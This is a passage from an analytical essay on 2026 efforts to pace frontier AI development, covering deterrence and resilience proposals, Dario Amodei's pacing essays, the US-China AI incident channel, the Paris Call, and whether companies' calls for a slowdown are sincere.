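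But resilience is expensive, and a country has to pay for it in advance. Mueller acknowledges in his earlier chapter that private companies may refuse to sacrifice efficiency for it. Resilience may also do little against an AI that escapes everyone's control, and it would not stop a company in second place from losing customers. It also conflicts with MAIM, because once a country hardens a data centre, its rival can no longer threaten it. Mazarr would resolve the conflict by having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while both improve their intelligence gathering and keep investing.

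AGI Rideout looks like the safer of the two proposals, mainly because it still works if a government misjudges its rival. But it depends heavily on AI progress being gradual enough for defenders to keep up. If progress were faster, a government in second place might value any threat it could still make against its rival.

### Attempts at restraint in 2026

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown itself.

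In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so they could check how it trains its models as well as test the results (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and their governments would try to bring in the rest of the world. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. However, companies that agree among themselves to slow down may run into antitrust law, the subject of *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

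Donald Trump had meanwhile asked American companies not to slow down. At a summit in Washington that ended on September 26, he and Xi Jinping agreed to a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*). Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and that a country in the lead does not open up to its rival.

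President Trump put the American lead over China in AI at one to two years, while Amodei, the head of a leading AI laboratory, put it at rarely more than six to twelve months, about half as long. Chinese officials presumably have their own estimate.

Two wider appeals followed in November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, then asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Neither appeal gives a company a way to confirm that a competitor has slowed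 down.

Amodei's second essay, on November 30, made more specific proposals. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists them, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing with government power to block unsafe models, and resident evaluators. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new frontier models, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It had also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models.

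If only American companies had to wait, and they lost a full day of progress for each day they waited, a single 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of a six-to-twelve-month lead. Amodei therefore combines the plan with tighter controls on chips going to China and better protection against theft. He still opposes a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

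Amodei's critics disagree with one another. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says nothing about who would supervise the regulators, and that rules for companies with large legal teams would keep newcomers out. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to superintelligence itself, when it could set a good example just as well from second place.

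### What the calls for a slowdown reveal

Altman and Amodei's public support for slowing everyone down fits a strong incentive to race at least as well as a weak one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather that both held back than that both raced, so leaders could sincerely campaign for a binding agreement and still race until they got one.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to negotiate an early end to the nuclear arms race, but the Soviet stockpile then grew for almost twenty years.

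A company may also have self-interested reasons to ask for rules. Rich companies can meet strict requirements more easily, and limits on China protect the American companies' lead. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must stay ahead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. It can hold that view and still want a slower race among American companies, but its support for restraint evidently doesn't extend to falling behind China.

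The sacrifices an actor makes while its rivals carry on are better evidence. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is a real sacrifice if American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart, and Amodei says that no safety or security incident forced it. The delay suggests that the incentive to race is not strong enough to rule out all unilateral restraint. It is hard to know how much more to infer, because outsiders can't see how Anthropic is using its chips and researchers in the meantime. It could be improving its existing products or preparing a faster start in January.
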